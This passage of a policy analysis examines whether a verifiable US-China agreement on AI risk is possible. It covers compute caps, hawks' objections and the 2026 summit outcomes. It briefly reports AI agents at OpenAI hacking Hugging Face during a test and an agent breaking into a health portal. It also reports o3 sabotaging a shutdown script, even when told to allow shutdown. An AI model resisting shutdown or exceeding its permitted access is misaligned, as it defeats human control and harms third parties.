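# China hawks' doubts about a verifiable US–China agreement on AI risk

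## Who doubts an AI agreement with China, and what kind of agreement is in dispute?

The United States and China build most of the world's strongest artificial intelligence (AI), and since 2024 their governments have talked, on and off, about its dangers. People in Washington disagree about whether the two countries could agree to binding limits. China hawks, who see China's ruling party as a hostile rival and whose priority is keeping the United States ahead of it, mostly think Beijing would break such an agreement and Americans would not find out in time. Many AI safety advocates, whose main concern is that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, reply that neither government wants to lose control of its own systems. They think this shared interest could sustain an agreement if each side could check the other's compliance.

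Both camps use the word "agreement" for things as different as a hotline and a complete stop to training new models. Several well-known hawks want a hotline but fear a stop to training, and these positions are consistent.

### Basic terms

Frontier AI means the most capable AI models at a given time. A company makes such a model in a training run, in which many thousands of specialised chips work together for weeks or months, adjusting the model's internal numbers until its output fits an enormous body of examples. The computing power used is called compute. Running the finished model to answer customers, which engineers call inference, also takes compute from the same sort of chips.

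Engineers measure the size of a training run in arithmetic operations (FLOP). Suppose a company runs 100,000 chips for 100 days, each able to perform 10^15 operations a second, and uses 40 percent of that capacity for useful work. A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so the run comes to 10^5 × 10^15 × 8.64 × 10^6 × 0.4, or about 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP. Half as many chips would reach the same total in 200 days. To work out the size of a run, an outsider therefore needs to know how many chips it used, how fast they were, how long they ran, and what share of their capacity did useful work.

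Compute matters more politically than data or talent because American companies design the best chips, friendly countries manufacture them, and Washington can forbid their sale. Dmitri Alperovitch, who chairs the think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator, called compute the "single most important input to winning" at a congressional hearing that the South China Morning Post covered. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for the AI company Anthropic, said access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the biggest factor within American control that could let China close the gap. A company short of chips can partly compensate through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs to copy its abilities cheaply. Ro Khanna, the top Democrat on the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, said in CBS News' *Rep. Ro Khanna on "Face the Nation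 with Margaret Brennan"* (2026) that Chinese companies copy American models this way.

Loss of control means that AI systems act against their operators' wishes and nobody can reliably stop them. A small example came in July 2026, when about 700 AI agents (programs that take actions by themselves) at OpenAI hacked another company, Hugging Face, during a test. OpenAI did not know until Hugging Face raised the alarm, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi's visit to Washington* (2026). In misuse, the system follows the orders of someone who intends harm. The advocates' argument from shared interest is strongest for loss of control and for misuse by terrorists, but weak for misuse by governments, because each government would like to use its own AI against the other.

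Verification is how one party checks that another is keeping an agreement. It might involve on-site inspectors, devices attached to chips, satellites and spies. It has to prevent breakout, in which one side cheats or withdraws and gains a decisive advantage before the other can respond, but it need not catch every small breach.

### Seven kinds of agreement

Here are the main possibilities, from the least constraining to the most, with what an inspector would have to see for each.

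1. Regular talks limit nothing, so an inspector has nothing to look at. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described one such forum in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a dialogue on "superintelligence". Super intelligence, or SI, is the name that the Trump administration has used for AI since September 2026.
2. An incident hotline lets one government warn the other about a serious accident. Trump and Xi agreed in September to set up a channel of this sort, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported. Each government decides for itself what to report. A quiet line may mean that nothing has gone wrong or that somebody is hiding it. Diplomats call hotlines and talks confidence-building measures: voluntary steps that reduce misunderstanding without limiting either side.
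3. A statement of principle commits both leaders to a rule in public. Biden and Xi made one in 2024, on keeping the decision to use nuclear weapons in human hands. Bessent said that Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026 that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). To check such a promise, an inspector would have to study the command software and procedures of the other side's armed forces, which are among the best-kept secrets a state has.
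4. Shared testing standards would oblige companies to examine new models for dangerous abilities in an agreed way. Bessent expects the two countries to exchange their best practices for testing, and that much needs no inspector. If the standard were binding, an inspector would want the test results, some proof that the company released the same model it had tested, and preferably a chance to run the tests independently.
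5. A ban on specified uses would forbid, say, helping anyone to make a biological weapon. Khanna wants safeguards against that, and also a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. An inspector would have to see what people do with a model, through records of requests, the safeguards on it and the logs of research projects.
6. A cap on training compute would forbid any training run above a fixed number of FLOP. An inspector would have to find the large data centres, count the chips in them, and establish which ones were training a model and for how long. Khanna has proposed checks that could tell training from inference. Depending on its level, a cap can produce pacing, which means slowing the improvement of frontier AI without stopping it.
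7. A halt would forbid frontier training altogether. The inspector no longer has to measure a run against a threshold, because any large run is a breach. But the inspector does have to establish that no such run is happening anywhere in a very large country, including at sites that nobody has declared, while thousands of chips go on legitimately serving customers. The reward for cheating is also greatest here, since the honest party is standing still.

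A ban on uses and a cap on compute pose different problems for an inspector. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, point out that one model can write a legal brief, draft a phishing campaign and help with protein design on the same day, "with no inspectable change in inventory". That is a serious difficulty for a ban on uses. It says much less about a cap on compute, because the chips are physical objects and a cap applies whatever the model is for. (The passage comes from a section that, by the two authors' own note, the AI model Claude 4.7 largely wrote, and it supports the point with an illustration and no study of verification.)

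Washington and Beijing have already agreed to talks, a hotline and statements of principle. The bitter dispute is over agreements that would require one government to let the other look inside its laboratories and data centres.

### The doubters

Michaela Dodge, a scholar at the National Institute for Public Policy, and Michael Hochberg, a physicist who has founded several chip companies, reject arms control for AI of any kind. They think Beijing favours it because China is behind and a general slowdown would give it time, and because it intends to cheat. The second reason rests on what later sections call asymmetric compliance, the claim that a democracy would obey a limit while an autocracy would evade it. They argue that American law would hold American companies to a treaty, while the Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies ignored it. Instead of an agreement, they want Washington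 and its allies to deny China chips, chipmaking tools, cloud access and expertise, and to develop AI as fast as they can. Their examples of cheating on arms treaties are Germany after Versailles and the Soviet Union; the Chinese conduct they cite is mostly about trade.

Matt Pottinger, deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, leaves an agreement out of his proposals rather than arguing against one. In his January testimony to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party* (Pottinger, 2026), he mainly argues for reversing the decision to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China. He would also close the loopholes through which Chinese companies rent or smuggle computing power, and press the Netherlands and Japan to tighten their own controls on chipmaking equipment. He hopes for a repeat of the 1980s, when Reagan's missile-defence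 research rattled the Soviet leadership. His proposals don't depend on whether Beijing would keep its word, because they require no commitments from Beijing.

Sean Durns, a foreign affairs analyst, thinks China would lie. In the Washington Examiner's *No to an AI armistice with China*, he adds that Americans would miss the lie because Beijing began shutting down many of the most important US intelligence sources in China about 15 years ago. This second doubt is separate from the first, since someone who thought Beijing as deceitful as Durns does might still sign an agreement if inspectors or instruments could replace the lost sources.

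The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, supports talks with China on AI but opposes enforceable limits. Its *AI Dialogue with China*, published the week before Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, recommends continuous talks, voluntary norms and crisis channels. It warns that officials who want something to show for a summit could turn useful talks into a binding framework. It also argues that AI has no equivalent of a warship's tonnage, because nobody can count a model's parameters (its internal numbers) in a way that tracks its capability. But compute caps usually limit chips and operations, not parameters. Whether operations track capability well enough is a fair but separate question.

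Chris McGuire, who led US–China AI policy on Biden's National Security Council and earlier worked on arms control with Russia, thinks an agreement could work, but only under certain conditions. His *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, also written before the May summit, calls an effective agreement unattainable as long as China believes it can catch up and does not fear punishment for breaking its word. He would therefore tighten export controls until the American lead had grown to eighteen or twenty-four months. At that point, he argues, Chinese leaders would be frightened by American systems they could not match, so they would see the value of even modest limits on those systems and be much more likely to comply. Until then, he would limit talks to safety and keep export controls out of them.

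McGuire says that any agreement made today would be "impossible to verify", but that once the United States has a wider lead, Beijing would keep its word because it would fear detection by superior American AI. He does not explain how a better model would find a secret data centre. A wider lead plausibly changes China's motives, but it does not obviously change what an inspector can see. He also does not say why a United States two years ahead would accept limits on itself.

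According to the Los Angeles Times, Trump's team was still split in September 2026 over whether to negotiate with China at all, and senior officials doubted that anyone could enforce or verify a deal. Daniel Remler, of the Center for a New American Security, told the newspaper that he was also cautious, but for a different reason. He accepts that the Chinese Communist Party would hate an uncontrollable AI, but thinks it a "huge leap" to conclude that Beijing wants a negotiated solution, particularly while it believes it is behind.

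### Party lines, and hawks who fear AI

In the spring, a politician's party was a poor guide to their view of AI talks with China. After the May summit, Semafor asked senators about the planned dialogue. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, saw no path to it, doubted that China was a trustworthy partner and expected theft of intellectual property. James Lankford, an Oklahoma Republican, supported the talks and hoped for "some kind of international agreement". Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat and former diplomat, was open to the idea but wanted details. These responses show that distrust of Beijing is not limited to Republicans, though three senators are too few to measure opinion in either party.

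By the autumn the parties had moved somewhat apart. On September 18 three House Democrats led a group of 26 in calling for AI diplomacy (House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats, *Meeks, Bera, Jacobs Lead 26 Democrats in Urging AI Diplomacy with China*, 2026). James Walkinshaw, a Virginia Democrat, argued in November that the Chinese Communist Party doesn't want rogue AI agents in its water systems any more than Americans do, as quoted in Robles and DiMolfetta's *Ongoing AI dialogue with China is necessary in coming Congress* (2026). Prominent Republicans were talking about the AI race. Speaker Mike Johnson warned that rushed regulation would lose it, and Senator Ted Cruz said that if there were going to be killer robots, he would rather they were American, both in CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*. Republican leaders were resisting domestic limits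 on American companies as much as a treaty, so their remarks are only indirect evidence of their views on an agreement with China.

China hawks can also worry about the technology itself. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, testified at *Algorithms and Authoritarians*, a 2025 hearing of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. According to Nimitz Tech's summary, he told members that the United States was in two races with China, one for economic and military dominance and another against time to control artificial superintelligence. Even Dodge and Hochberg's paper includes a similar warning, in the section that Claude largely wrote. It describes a 2025 experiment in which Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, tried to shut down OpenAI's model o3 while it was working. The model sabotaged the shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs,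 and in 7 of 100 when the researchers had explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. Dodge and Hochberg conclude that it is important to control the spread of such systems by keeping them from adversaries. They say little about American systems that resist their American operators.

Anthropic does not fit neatly on either side. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants to slow frontier AI development, and also to keep democracies' lead over autocracies as large as possible so that there is room to slow down. Sarah Heck, who runs its public policy, told an audience in September, "You cannot do safety from second place." Fox Business' *Lawmakers grapple with questions of safety vs speed in AI race* described members of both parties on the House China committee as adamant that the United States must lead. Most of these people want an American lead, but they disagree about whether that lead is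 a reason to avoid an agreement or would make one an acceptable risk.

### The advocates

Supporters of an agreement vary in their approach, but few ask anyone to trust Beijing. Connor Leahy, US executive director of ControlAI, a nonprofit that works on existential risk from AI, wants an international regime in which the two countries monitor each other and neither pursues machines that improve themselves. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) proposes a pact designed to work without trust, using shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. Salib (2026) takes a harder line in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, arguing that Beijing will refuse any pacing deal that leaves it permanently second, so Washington should use the threat of throttling China to get a mutual one. Writing for a general audience, josefely (2026) argues in *How could the US and China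 verifiably slow AI?* that a slowdown by one country alone would fail, which makes verification especially important, and cites a poll in which 64 percent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. Khanna is the group's most visible ally in Congress and invokes Reagan's "trust, but verify." According to IANS's *US lawmaker warns of catastrophic AI risks*, he has asked three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, whether they would admit independent inspectors. The same companies had let the deadline pass on his earlier request to join American laboratories in slowing down.

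### How far ahead is the United States?

McGuire's and Salib's arguments both depend on the size of the American lead, but they reach nearly opposite conclusions. McGuire thinks a bigger lead would get China to negotiate, while Salib thinks China will not sign an agreement that would keep it behind.

McGuire puts the lead at eight months, without giving a source or a method. A lag in months usually means the time it took a Chinese model to match the level an American model had reached. The figure depends on how the models are compared. Comparing models that anyone may download can give one number and comparing performance on hacking tasks another, and neither comparison includes models that companies have not released. McGuire also says that capability doubles every four months. On that assumption, an eight-month lead is two doublings, or a factor of four, and the eighteen to twenty-four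 months he would like is four and a half to six doublings, or a factor of roughly 23 to 64. He does not say exactly what is doubling, so these factors show little beyond how large a lead he wants.

The gap in hardware looks far larger than an eight-month lag would suggest. McGuire estimates that in 2026 China will produce only about 2 percent as much AI computing power as American firms. That figure leaves out the American chips that Chinese companies have bought, smuggled or rented through the cloud, which help explain how China can trail by less than a year while producing so little. Pottinger told Congress that the best American chips were about five times as powerful as the best from Huawei, China's leading designer, and would be seventeen times as powerful by 2027. His figures compare single chips rather than national output, and they also come from McGuire, so they don't independently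 confirm McGuire's estimate.

Statements by Chinese scientists are better evidence for the direction of the trend. Pottinger quoted some from a January 2026 meeting at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Lin Junyang of Alibaba gave at most a 20 percent chance that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese within five years, and Tang Jie of Zhipu AI thought the gap might be widening. They know their own constraints, though engineers who want more chips have some reason to stress the shortage. Jensen Huang of Nvidia had said in November 2025 that China was "nanoseconds behind", but Nvidia has an interest in selling chips there.

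The size of the American lead also determines how much time inspectors would have to detect a secret programme. If both countries agreed to a halt tomorrow and China secretly continued at its present pace, it would reach today's American level in about eight months, on McGuire's estimate. A hidden programme would probably be slower, because it would have fewer chips and no new American models to distil.

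## What have Washington and Beijing agreed on AI so far?

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to formal government talks on AI when they met in Woodside, California, in November 2023. Officials held the first round in Geneva six months later. Researchers at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government nuclear weapons laboratory, called the results modest in *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025). Biden and Xi issued a statement on nuclear launch decisions later in 2024, but officials held no second round, and formal talks on AI risk lapsed for two years.

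### Beijing, May 2026

Trump visited Beijing from May 13 to 15, 2026. Four days after he left, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun announced that the two presidents had agreed to an AI dialogue between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Guo did not specify an agenda, delegation or date.

Bessent counted the planned talks on "AI protocols" among the visit's three most important achievements. He described their purpose narrowly, as keeping powerful models away from non-state actors such as terrorists. He thought talks could start within four to eight weeks, by mid-July at the latest. Beijing did not confirm that timetable, according to a newsletter on Chinese AI policy, *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

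The same newsletter collected the views of Chinese scholars, who do not speak for the government but do shape debate there. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University thought a sweeping framework unrealistic and proposed narrower work, including technical exchanges on testing, joint rehearsals of an AI emergency, shared vocabulary, and a way to communicate about incidents. Washington and Beijing have since agreed to set up a way to communicate about incidents, and Bessent hopes for technical exchanges on testing. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University raised a point that matters more for any stronger agreement. She wrote that China would not accept "being folded passively into" rules for risk assessment and technology review that the United States had written alone. An inspection regime designed in Washington would face that objection whether or not Beijing intended to cheat.

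### The White House, September 2026

Bessent's summer deadline seems to have slipped. The two countries' trade negotiators discussed AI on September 19 and 20, during consultations before Xi's state visit, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Bessent used those meetings to press for a channel for reporting incidents, Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. If that was the first session since May, it came about two months late.

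Xi was in Washington from September 23 to 25. The White House published a fact sheet on the visit late on the last evening, and the Chinese government published its own list of eight "deliverables and understandings" the next day. AI was seventh on the Chinese list, according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) printed the AI passages from both documents together.

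| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agree on its "establishment" |
| Purpose | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
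| Incidents | A "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | A "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

The two passages are each three sentences long and differ very little apart from the name. Both refer to the "next" exchange, so both governments evidently counted an earlier one, presumably the discussion on the weekend before the summit.

Washington and Beijing gave different accounts of what to call the technology. The White House said both sides had agreed on "super intelligence", and Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" the term. The Chinese foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", as quoted in Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, and kept writing "AI". The difference matters little by itself. But researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than any human, and no such system exists, so by that definition there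 has never been a superintelligence incident. The administration means AI in general. An official who had to decide quickly whether an event counted would want that definition in writing.

The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. The Chinese list puts this outside the eight numbered items, and it doesn't mention AI.

### What the incident channel would carry

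Before the summit, the United States proposed an alert system for AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). This proposal is the best public clue to what Washington wants from the channel. The White House fact sheet does not define an incident, and Berkowitz noted that it was also unclear what each government would have to tell the other.

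Several specialists gave VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, different views of which incidents would meet the threshold for notification. Paul Triolo, who advises companies on Chinese technology policy at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, expected a notification when an autonomous agent gained unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

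Australia said this year that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government health data portal. Had the portal been Chinese, Triolo's trigger would have required Washington to call Beijing, while Chan's would have done so only if the intrusion had caused serious damage. A low threshold produces many calls, some of which embarrass the company concerned and help the other side's hackers, but a high one may delay the first call until the damage is done.

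Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguished accidents and unexpected behaviour in AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. The channel is much better suited to accidents and unexpected behaviour than to attacks. A government whose laboratory has lost track of an agent has good reason to warn the other side, which might otherwise mistake the agent for an attack. But a government that launched an attack has no reason to report it, and would deny it if the victim called. The victim might still learn something from the speed and detail of the denial.

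Triolo also pointed to the practical obstacle that neither government can share what its companies do not tell it. Each would first need a domestic rule requiring big developers to report serious incidents, and then technical staff to assess the reports. Even this may not be enough, because a company can fail to notice an incident it caused, as OpenAI did in July's attack on Hugging Face.

### New York and Shenzhen, November 2026

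Bessent gave the fullest American account of the dialogue on November 10, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. The dialogue's purpose had grown since May. He said it should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" as well as guard against shared risks. He expected the two sides to compare their methods for testing models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. The Straits Times reported that he told the audience to "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the two countries and said the Shenzhen summit the following week would advance the dialogue.

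Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19 for about an hour, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. In the Chinese government's account, both sides promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough. Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control", according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The White House had not published its own account when CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* appeared after the summit.

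The presidents discussed AI in November, but it is unclear whether officials also held the separate exchange that both governments had promised for that month. Bessent spoke to CNBC after returning to Washington. In the Reuters report of that interview, carried in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he discusses the understanding on military decisions and chips but mentions no session of the dialogue, delegation or exchange of testing methods. On trade, China's commerce ministry announced that the new Board of Trade had held its first meeting by video on November 13 and that a working group on agriculture would follow. Neither government is known to have announced anything so definite about the AI dialogue.

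BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the two presidents agreed to set up minimum guardrails for managing AI safety. This claim deserves little weight because BigGo is a news aggregator, and neither Bessent's interview nor the Chinese account contains any such agreement beyond the principle on military decisions.

Three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department had issued rules to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced American chips in data centres abroad. Beijing objected, but did not mention chips in its account of the summit. McGuire had wanted to keep export controls out of any talks on AI safety, and as far as the public record shows, the administration has done so.

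### No limit, no inspection, no penalty

None of the documents from Beijing, Washington or Shenzhen limits what either country may build, how much compute it may use, or when it may release a model. They also give neither side a way to check what the other is doing and set no penalty for breaking a promise.

Either government could break its commitments so far only by skipping a meeting, keeping quiet about an accident, or letting a machine make a military decision, and the other side might never discover the last two. This record is therefore almost no evidence of whether Beijing would honour a cap on compute, which is what hawks and advocates disagree about. It is a small reason to doubt that either government treats the talks as urgent. The R Street Institute feared that summit diplomacy would turn useful talks into a binding framework, but this has not happened in three summits.

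Washington has rejected a binding framework at least as firmly as Beijing has. Trump dismissed fears that AI could end humanity as a "sick conspiracy" to help China catch up, while Beijing accused Amodei of fearmongering to keep America ahead. After the September summit, Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". In Shenzhen, Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit that some elements of AI were bad and needed careful handling, but that he opposed any global regulation and anything else that might restrain the technology, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*.

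Hawks usually see Beijing as the obstacle, because they expect it to sign a limit and then evade it. But for now, the American president would not sign one. Washington could at least find out whether Beijing would accept inspectors by offering an agreement, but it has not done so.

At a Council on Foreign Relations panel after the September summit, McGuire said its limited results might already be close to the most the relationship allows while China believes it can catch up. He still thought the dialogue was worth having, to build confidence and help both governments understand the risks. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology similarly told VOA that the realistic short-term goal was a conversation about how each side sees those risks.

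Some members of Congress want more than that. The 26 House Democrats who called for AI diplomacy a week before Xi's visit got a dialogue, but Khanna's proposed bans and checks appear in neither government's text. Democrats won both chambers in the November midterms. Congress cannot negotiate with Beijing, but from January Democrats will lead the committees that can question the officials who do.

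## Are talks on AI risk a Chinese way to slow American progress?

Some hawks think Beijing talks about AI risk in order to hold American companies back. Dodge and Hochberg make the case most directly, and it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. China is behind, especially in frontier models and the hardware that runs them.
2. A general slowdown helps whoever is behind.
3. American companies would obey a limit and Chinese companies would not.
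4. So Beijing wants arms control for AI, and it wants talks because they may lead there.

Dodge and Hochberg write about arms control rather than talks. A hotline does not slow either country's AI progress, so anyone who uses their argument against the current talks must also assume that the talks will lead to binding limits.

### Would a slowdown help China?

Analysts agree that China is behind but disagree about how far. *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, from Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, collected several estimates in May 2026. The US government's AI testing centre reportedly found the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the best American models, the same figure McGuire gave. The research group Epoch AI estimated an average lag of roughly seven months, and Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, said about six. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing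 the U.S.–China AI Race* puts the gap at only two to three months. It also notes that four of the six most-used models on the marketplace OpenRouter in April were Chinese, but customers often choose a model because it is cheap.

*US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites a Stanford report that found a difference of just 2.7 percent between the best American and Chinese models. A small difference in scores can still represent months of work. On LMArena, a site where people compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which, the American lead was 27.7 rating points. At that margin, the top American model would beat the top Chinese model in about 54 of every 100 contests. On expert-level tasks the lead was 46.3 points, or about 57 wins in 100. The American advantage is therefore larger on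 difficult work, which is also where dangerous abilities are likely to appear.

Whether a slowdown helps the country that is behind depends on how the slowdown is designed. Suppose, on McGuire's figures, that the American lead is two doublings and each doubling takes four months. Here is what would happen over the next sixteen months under four arrangements.

| Arrangement | American progress | Chinese progress | American lead at the end |
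|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 4 doublings | 4 doublings | 2 doublings |
| Both countries slow to half speed | 2 doublings | 2 doublings | 2 doublings |
| Both obey a cap at today's American level | None | 2 doublings | None |
| The United States slows to half speed and China does not slow | 2 doublings | 4 doublings | None |

If both countries slow equally, China doesn't catch up, and it would need sixteen months instead of eight to cover the same two doublings. A cap lets China catch up even if it doesn't cheat. The last row shows the asymmetric compliance that Dodge and Hochberg expect.

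Chinese commentators have a suspicion that mirrors the hawks'. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, told Qi that a leader who finds it harder to stay ahead naturally wants everyone else to slow down. He thought American companies "all want others to slow down while they keep running." Ma and the hawks could both be right, since an equal slowdown protects the leader and a cap helps the follower. (The arithmetic assumes that Chinese progress does not depend on American progress. Chinese companies learn partly by distilling American models, so if American progress stopped they would probably approach the cap more slowly than the table suggests.)

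The premise that a slowdown helps the follower can also give Washington a reason to negotiate. Geopolitechs points out that if the United States required safety reviews before companies released their strongest models, Chinese companies would catch up faster. Washington would then want China to adopt similar reviews. A deal that also slowed China somewhat would be better than no deal for an American who expects the United States to slow down anyway.

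None of this shows what Beijing wants. A government may fail to pursue something that would benefit it because it hasn't thought of the option, doesn't believe it is available, or wants something else more.

### Three possible motives

Hawks often treat three different Chinese aims as one. Dodge and Hochberg describe the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed in 2025, as an opportunity to speed the flow of technology to China and its allies, shape the rules in Beijing's favour and slow the leader in AI. A government could have any one of these aims without the others, and each should produce different behaviour.

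If Beijing mainly wanted to slow the United States, it would propose caps or pauses and welcome Americans who called for them. If it wanted chips and know-how, its officials would raise export controls at every meeting and perhaps offer safety promises in exchange for looser controls. If it wanted to write the rules, it would produce charters, standards and new organisations.

### Geneva, May 2024

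The Geneva talks took place behind closed doors on May 14, 2024. An American official had said beforehand that the meeting would focus on exchanging views and that he expected no joint statement (Han 2024, *Beijing, Washington to hold first high-level talks on 'risks'*). The lack of an agreement is therefore not evidence that China negotiated in bad faith.

According to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson* (2024), the leaders of the American side were Tarun Chhabra, then senior director for technology and national security at the White House, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology. The Commerce Department also sent officials. China's co-chair was Yang Tao, head of the foreign ministry's North American and Oceanian department, according to the Chinese account that Geopolitechs (2024) translated. His delegation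 included officials from the science and industry ministries, the state planning commission, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office.

The Americans said that AI systems should be safe, secure and trustworthy, and they complained about misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese delegation said the United Nations should play the leading role in governing AI, and that China would work with others on widely accepted standards. According to the Chinese account, it also took a "stern stance" on American restrictions. PBS's *In first AI dialogue, US cites misuse of AI by China* likewise reported a polite meeting with a complaint from each side. The Diplomat noted that Biden announced steep new tariffs on Chinese goods the same day, including duties of over 100 percent on electric vehicles. The tariffs gave Chinese officials a reason to complain about economic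 pressure, even without a hidden plan.

McGuire describes the Geneva talks as mismatched, with Washington sending leading technical experts to discuss the greatest shared risks and Beijing sending diplomats who complained about chip controls. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, who supports new talks, gives almost the same account. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026), he says the Chinese side's motive was to get the export controls lifted. The agreement between a sceptic and a supporter makes this account credible, but both give the American version. The published delegation lists are less lopsided, because Beijing also sent officials from its technical ministries. The American leaders were specialists in technology policy, as Project Syndicate noted, and not necessarily people who build AI systems. The delegations differed more clearly in who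 led them and what they chose to talk about.

The Geneva talks are good evidence that Beijing wanted relief from chip controls and some evidence that it wanted to help write the rules, but no evidence that it wanted to slow the United States. Neither government's account, nor McGuire's or Singer's, describes a Chinese official asking American companies to train smaller models or release them later. Chinese officials complained mainly about the restraints on China.

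### Chips and know-how

The Diplomat suggested after Geneva that China might win access to better chips by making credible commitments on safety. Singer says the United States rejected a chips-for-safety deal in 2024 and should reject it again. Beijing hasn't obtained such a deal since, and Washington tightened its chip rules just before the Shenzhen summit.

According to the Reuters report in The Straits Times, Bessent told CNBC after that summit that Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the most advanced chip they can buy under licence, because they were trying to build their own supply. This is evidence against the idea that Beijing's main purpose in the talks is to obtain American chips. But Chinese buyers may be holding out for better ones, and Bessent has reason to play down differences within the administration over chip sales.

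Chinese companies have quicker ways to get American know-how than a diplomatic meeting. In September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to distil American models, according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China*. China's commerce ministry called the charge groundless and said many AI companies used distillation. If the American agencies are right, Chinese engineers can already learn a great deal by querying American models, and a few officials comparing safety procedures would add little.

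### China's plans for global rules

There is plenty of evidence that Beijing wants to write the rules, partly because it says so openly. China put forward a Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. Science and Technology Daily (2026), a Chinese state newspaper, presents it as one of the first comprehensive frameworks from a major country and quotes its call for a "prudent and responsible attitude" to military AI. The same article accuses the United States of militarising frontier AI, citing a report that the National Security Agency had used Anthropic's Mythos model in offensive hacking. The initiative is at least useful to Beijing as a way to criticise Washington.

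Premier Li Qiang followed this in July 2025 with a Global AI Governance Action Plan and a proposal for a World AI Cooperation Organization, which he announced at a conference in Shanghai. The proposals cover cooperation, technology sharing and governance frameworks, and the new organisation would rival the American and British institutes that test frontier models. These details come from the section of Dodge and Hochberg's paper that Claude largely wrote. In the part they wrote themselves, Dodge and Hochberg confirm only that China issued a plan calling for international cooperation on developing and regulating AI.

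As described, the plan supports the suspicion that Beijing wants influence and, less strongly, the suspicion that it wants technology, but it includes no cap on training and no pause. The organisation could slow American companies only if Washington joined it and accepted its rules, or if other governments required companies to meet its standards to sell in their markets.

In *China's AI Strategy*, the Chinese scholar Di Dongsheng urges Beijing to take a more direct route to influence, using subsidies, finance and diplomatic pressure to persuade as many countries as possible to adopt Chinese AI early in the competition. Di does not set policy, but his plan depends on Chinese companies expanding quickly and would work whether or not American companies slowed down.

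Beijing's wish to write global rules can also make it wary of talking to Washington alone. According to Geopolitechs, some Chinese analysts fear that a two-power arrangement would undercut China's emphasis on the United Nations and its claim to speak for developing countries. McGuire says the Chinese government has long sought an AI safety dialogue, and it may have pressed for one privately. But in 2026 the public push came at least as much from Washington as from China. In April, a US Treasury official announced that AI would be on the agenda in Beijing. Two weeks later, when a reporter asked about plans for official discussions, the Chinese foreign ministry said it had no information.

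### Beijing's answer to the slowdown calls

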